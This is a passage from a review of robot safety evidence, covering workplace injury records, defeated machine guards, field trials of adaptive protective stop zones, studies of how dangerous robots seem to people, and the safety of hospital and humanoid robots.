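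## How robots have performed among workers, patients and residents

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because they know how often each crashes and how far each drives. Records of robot accidents list injuries but rarely show how many hours people spent near the robots. They also omit the injuries that protective stops prevented.

### Injury records

Robots rarely kill workers. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths over 26 years, fewer than two a year. Serious injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the typical injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head or torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23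 and mainly broke people's legs and feet.

These reports miss many accidents. Employers must tell OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, about any hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye, but a broken wrist that needs no admission doesn't have to be reported. The reports also cover only employers under federal OSHA, so states with their own safety agencies are largely missing.

Insurance claims include milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. Many of the injuries had little to do with a moving robot, and a stop rule would have made no difference to most of these. About 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. In at least 19% of the claims,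 the robot had no power at the time.

The same study classified 76% of the claims as involving collaboration between a worker and a robot. That category includes ordinary factory tasks such as welding and handling materials, and the records begin in 2001, before modern collaborative arms were common, so the figure probably doesn't mean that such arms caused the claims.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, but they lacked the employee numbers to calculate an injury rate, so fewer factory jobs could explain part of the decline.

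In 2020, Germany had about one accident for every 2,300 industrial robots, counting only accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days, according to Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*. The company, which makes collaborative arms, calculates that the rate improved by 6–7% a year from 2013. Most industrial robots work behind fences, so this figure is a poor guide to the risk of sharing a space with an unfenced one.

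### Missing, defeated and inadequate safeguards

The records rarely show whether a protective function was missing, defeated or inadequate, so there is no reliable figure for how many injuries involved one of these problems. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, gives two reasons: injury records had no standard codes for robots, and they contained little detail about how each accident happened. In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a robot with one, but the descriptions of the other 590 did not specify whether there was a cage. The known cases cannot show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because nobody counted how many people worked near each kind.

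Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined South Korean records of 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. The robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body in 191 of them and hit the worker in 134. They attribute 148 of the accidents, or 40%, to people entering dangerous places, and suspect haste and heavy workloads as underlying causes.

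Classifying these accidents as unsafe behaviour leaves out the role of the safeguards. A worker may be able to reach a moving robot because the fence is missing, someone bypassed the gate, or the job requires access. About 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance, when people often have to work inside the fence. Another 46% happened during operation, typically in abnormal situations, such as when a worker removed a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

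A safeguard can also stop a robot and still fail to protect the worker. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old who entered a robot enclosure on 2 December 2024 to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot, but a coworker who did not know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. A scanner covering the whole enclosure might have saved him, as might a padlock on the controls that only he could remove. A faster stop would not have, because the robot had already stopped when the coworker reset it.

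### Fixed and adaptive stop zones

Serious injuries are too rare for a short trial to compare, so trials of adaptive protection mostly measure lost time. The most relevant field trial, in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, took place in two working production cells at two companies. Both cells already used a laser scanner with a warning field and a protective field. The researchers adjusted the size of the protective field as follows:

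1. A depth camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts.
2. Software distinguished people working at the cell from people passing by.
3. The software replayed the recorded paths against several possible protective fields and counted the stops each field would have caused.
4. It recommended the field that would lose the least time to stops and slow movement combined.
5. A safety engineer reviewed the recommendation before anyone changed the cell.

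Every field on the list satisfies the protective-distance formula, so someone who steps into an unusual place still has the required protection. The camera is not connected to the robot's controls, so a tracking error can lead to a poor recommendation but cannot prevent a stop.

In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. A robot with a smaller field usually has to move more slowly. With the reaction time, deceleration and margin that Parma and colleagues used for their speed limit, the permitted speed would fall from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s. The smaller field can still save time if many people walk past. Suppose the robot spends ten minutes of every hour at top speed and loses 15 s at each stop. The lower speed adds 2.6 minutes an hour, so the smaller field saves time overall if it prevents at least 11 stops an hour.

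Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Because of confidentiality agreements, the paper omits most of the data, including the number of workers, the number of stops and the smallest distance between a worker and the robot. Other changes at the companies could therefore explain some of the gain.

Zones that change from moment to moment have saved more time under simpler conditions. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* reports that Scalera and colleagues cut the time for a task by up to 60.8%, compared with fixed zones, by continually resizing the zones around an arm according to how quickly it could stop. Such tests generally use simulation or a single laboratory arm making standard movements, and they assume that the software already has the person's position.

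The second field trial, in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put an unfenced two-armed robot on an electric-motor line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. A neural network located people and obstacles in lidar data. If someone entered an outer zone, the robot slowed to a speed meant to keep any contact within force limits. If they entered an inner zone, it stopped, then resumed by itself once they left.

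The robot made 108 motors in that time. Workers came to load parts or collect motors every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 20 to 26 times. Even if nobody was injured, so few visits would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one visit in eight leads to an injury. The robot's manufacturer ran the trial in its own factory.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with a recorded person (Parma and colleagues) | Predictive controller and classical speed limit | 994 rounds instead of 41 |
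| Simulation and laboratory (Scalera and colleagues) | Moving zones and fixed zones | Up to 60.8% less task time |
| Field, two cells (*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*) | Resized field and original field | 9% higher productivity |
| Field, one production line (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*) | Full run and nominal cycle without safety pauses or slowdowns | About 172 s per motor instead of 159 s, or 8% longer |

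None of these trials separates the effect of the stop rule from the effect of slowing down for context. The closest laboratory comparison is Cosgun's test of a speed map, which covered only one route. No published field study appears to have tested a complete two-layer design among workers, patients or residents. The two production cells come nearest, because slow observation there led to a change in a fast stop rule, but this happened only once and an engineer had to approve it.

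Companies may be slow to adopt adaptive zones even if the zones save time. The team that resized the protective fields found no test customers beyond the first two companies. Changing an approved cell requires a new risk assessment, and some companies worried about data protection. In a survey of German robot installers, 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessments, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already running.

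### Perceived danger and trust

A robot can be safe and still frighten people, who may then refuse its help. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, developed a questionnaire to measure how dangerous a robot seems to people. Its 12 questions cover the chance of physical injury, how threatening the robot seems, how alert the person feels, and emotions such as nervousness. People answer each on a six-point scale, and the score is the average. In tests with videos, the questionnaire was better than an established one on perceived safety at predicting how people would rank robots by danger.

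The researchers also tested the effect of speed with a real robot. Each of 21 participants watched Spot, a four-legged robot, take a screwdriver from a board, walk towards them and drop it about 1 m in front of them. The average score was 2.09 when the robot walked at 0.5 m/s and 2.37 at 2 m/s. Based on the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.05 to 0.51 points.

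At four times the speed, the robot carried 16 times the kinetic energy, but the score rose by only about 0.3 points. This may be partly because participants knew about the safeguards, including a limit on how far the robot could walk. The arm also dropped the screwdriver faster in the fast condition, so walking speed may not account for the whole difference. The robot stopped at the same distance each time, so the experiment could not show how distance affects perceived danger.

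Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, combined speed and distance in a safety index that can differ from person to person. For a person and a robot moving closer together, it is

G = [(d − D_min − v²/(2a)) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

and it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Here d is the distance between them, v the speed at which it shrinks, and a the robot's maximum deceleration. D_min is 0.46 m, the edge of what researchers call intimate space, and D_max is 3.7 m, where public space begins. The exponent ρ is higher for people who need more distance to feel safe.

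The table shows where the index reaches 0.5 if v is 0.75 m/s and a is 1 m/s².

| Person | ρ | Distance at which the index is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable near robots | 0.5 | 1.55 m |
| Neutral | 1 | 2.36 m |
| Cautious | 2 | 3.03 m |

Slowing to 0.3 m/s shortens each of these distances by only 0.24 m. According to this formula, a robot at these low speeds would reassure a cautious person far more by keeping its distance than by slowing further.

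Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to the answers of 61 people, mostly young students, in a simulated medical evacuation. A wheeled robot carried 31 people and passed 30 others who stood nearby. It drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, or a hidden operator drove it at 0.5 m/s. People who felt calm and found the robot's behaviour consistent tended to feel safer. Those it carried felt less safe on repeated trips, which suggests that familiarity does not always reassure people. The researchers fitted ρ after the trials, so they did not test whether a robot that used a personal value of ρ would make anyone feel safer.

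Neither experiment measured trust after needless stops. Unexplained stops would plausibly reduce trust, given the link between consistency and perceived safety, but people might also see an unnecessary stop as a sign of caution. Restarts can unsettle people too. Eight of the 126 humanoid events that Wen collected were startle reactions, and their typical warning signs included an unexpected restart.

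### Why workers bypass protection

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that safeguards had been defeated on an average of 27.2% of the machines they knew, with 17.2% defeated temporarily for certain tasks and 10% permanently.

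| Safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
| --- | --- |
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 15% |

The survey covers all kinds of machinery, and its figures are estimates, not inspection results. Respondents were recruited through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so people with a strong interest in the problem may have been more likely to answer. Even a much lower figure would be serious, because a low calculated failure rate does not protect people near a machine whose safety function someone has disabled.

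Workers usually defeat safeguards that slow or block a task. Survey respondents most often named finding and clearing faults as the occasion (63%), followed by setting up and repairing machines. People defeat light barriers and similar devices least often, and DGUV suggests this is because they get in the way less. This fits the idea that fewer needless stops would reduce bypassing, but the survey did not ask about false stops separately. An F-16 pilot made a similar prediction about false recoveries by Auto GCAS.

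Even with a better stop zone, workers would still have some reasons to bypass protection. For example, someone looking for a fault may have to watch the machine move from close up, which requires a safe slow mode. Management also matters. Respondents estimated that bypassing affected 33% of machines where superiors tolerated it, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard, and another quarter knew of a near accident.

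### Hospital and delivery robots

Hospital delivery robots share corridors with patients and visitors. They work without fences, so they rely on low speed, sensors and stop rules. There appears to be no published injury rate for Diligent Robotics' Moxi or similar robots.

Workplace records generally leave out patients, visitors and residents because they are not employees. Health care and social assistance account for only 12 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, but few robots worked in hospitals for much of the period they cover. Mobile robots of all kinds account for 64 of the claims. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

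Injuries like this are one reason Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance that detects individual limbs. Hospital delivery robots need it too, because a scanner that reliably detects a standing adult may miss a foot stretched out from a wheelchair.

Laboratory tests such as the Reflex-Plan experiments in a mock hospital could not show how often a robot would injure someone on a real ward.

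### Humanoids at work and at home

Humanoids have done much of their early factory and warehouse work apart from people, as in the enclosed cell that Ding and colleagues studied. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, began commercial warehouse work in 2024, also in an area closed to people. Separation makes the safety case much simpler, because no one is within reach if the robot takes a second to come to a balanced stand or even falls over.

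Existing robot standards give little guidance on machines that fall when they lose power. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was unfinished in 2025, so manufacturers could not yet certify a humanoid to it. Because it covers industrial robots, it would not by itself set the requirements for robots in family homes.

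In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards.

There is no injury rate for humanoids either. Half of Wen's collection came from online videos, and it includes 15 blows from an arm or torso and 12 cases of crushing or pinching during handovers. These cases help designers decide what to guard against. Wen also tested a method for keeping humanoids from falling onto people, but only in simulation.

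Homes are harder to make safe than factories because fences can't separate robots from people in a kitchen, and residents include children with no safety training. Evidence about household hazards comes mainly from simulators and videos, such as those in HomeSafe-Bench, so it cannot show how often residents would be hurt. A household humanoid has to rely largely on low weight, soft surfaces and limited force for safety.

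Low weight alone would not make a fall harmless. The 35 kg humanoid in the earlier example would have to weigh less than about 14 kg for its fall to release no more energy than the hospital robot carries at 1 m/s.
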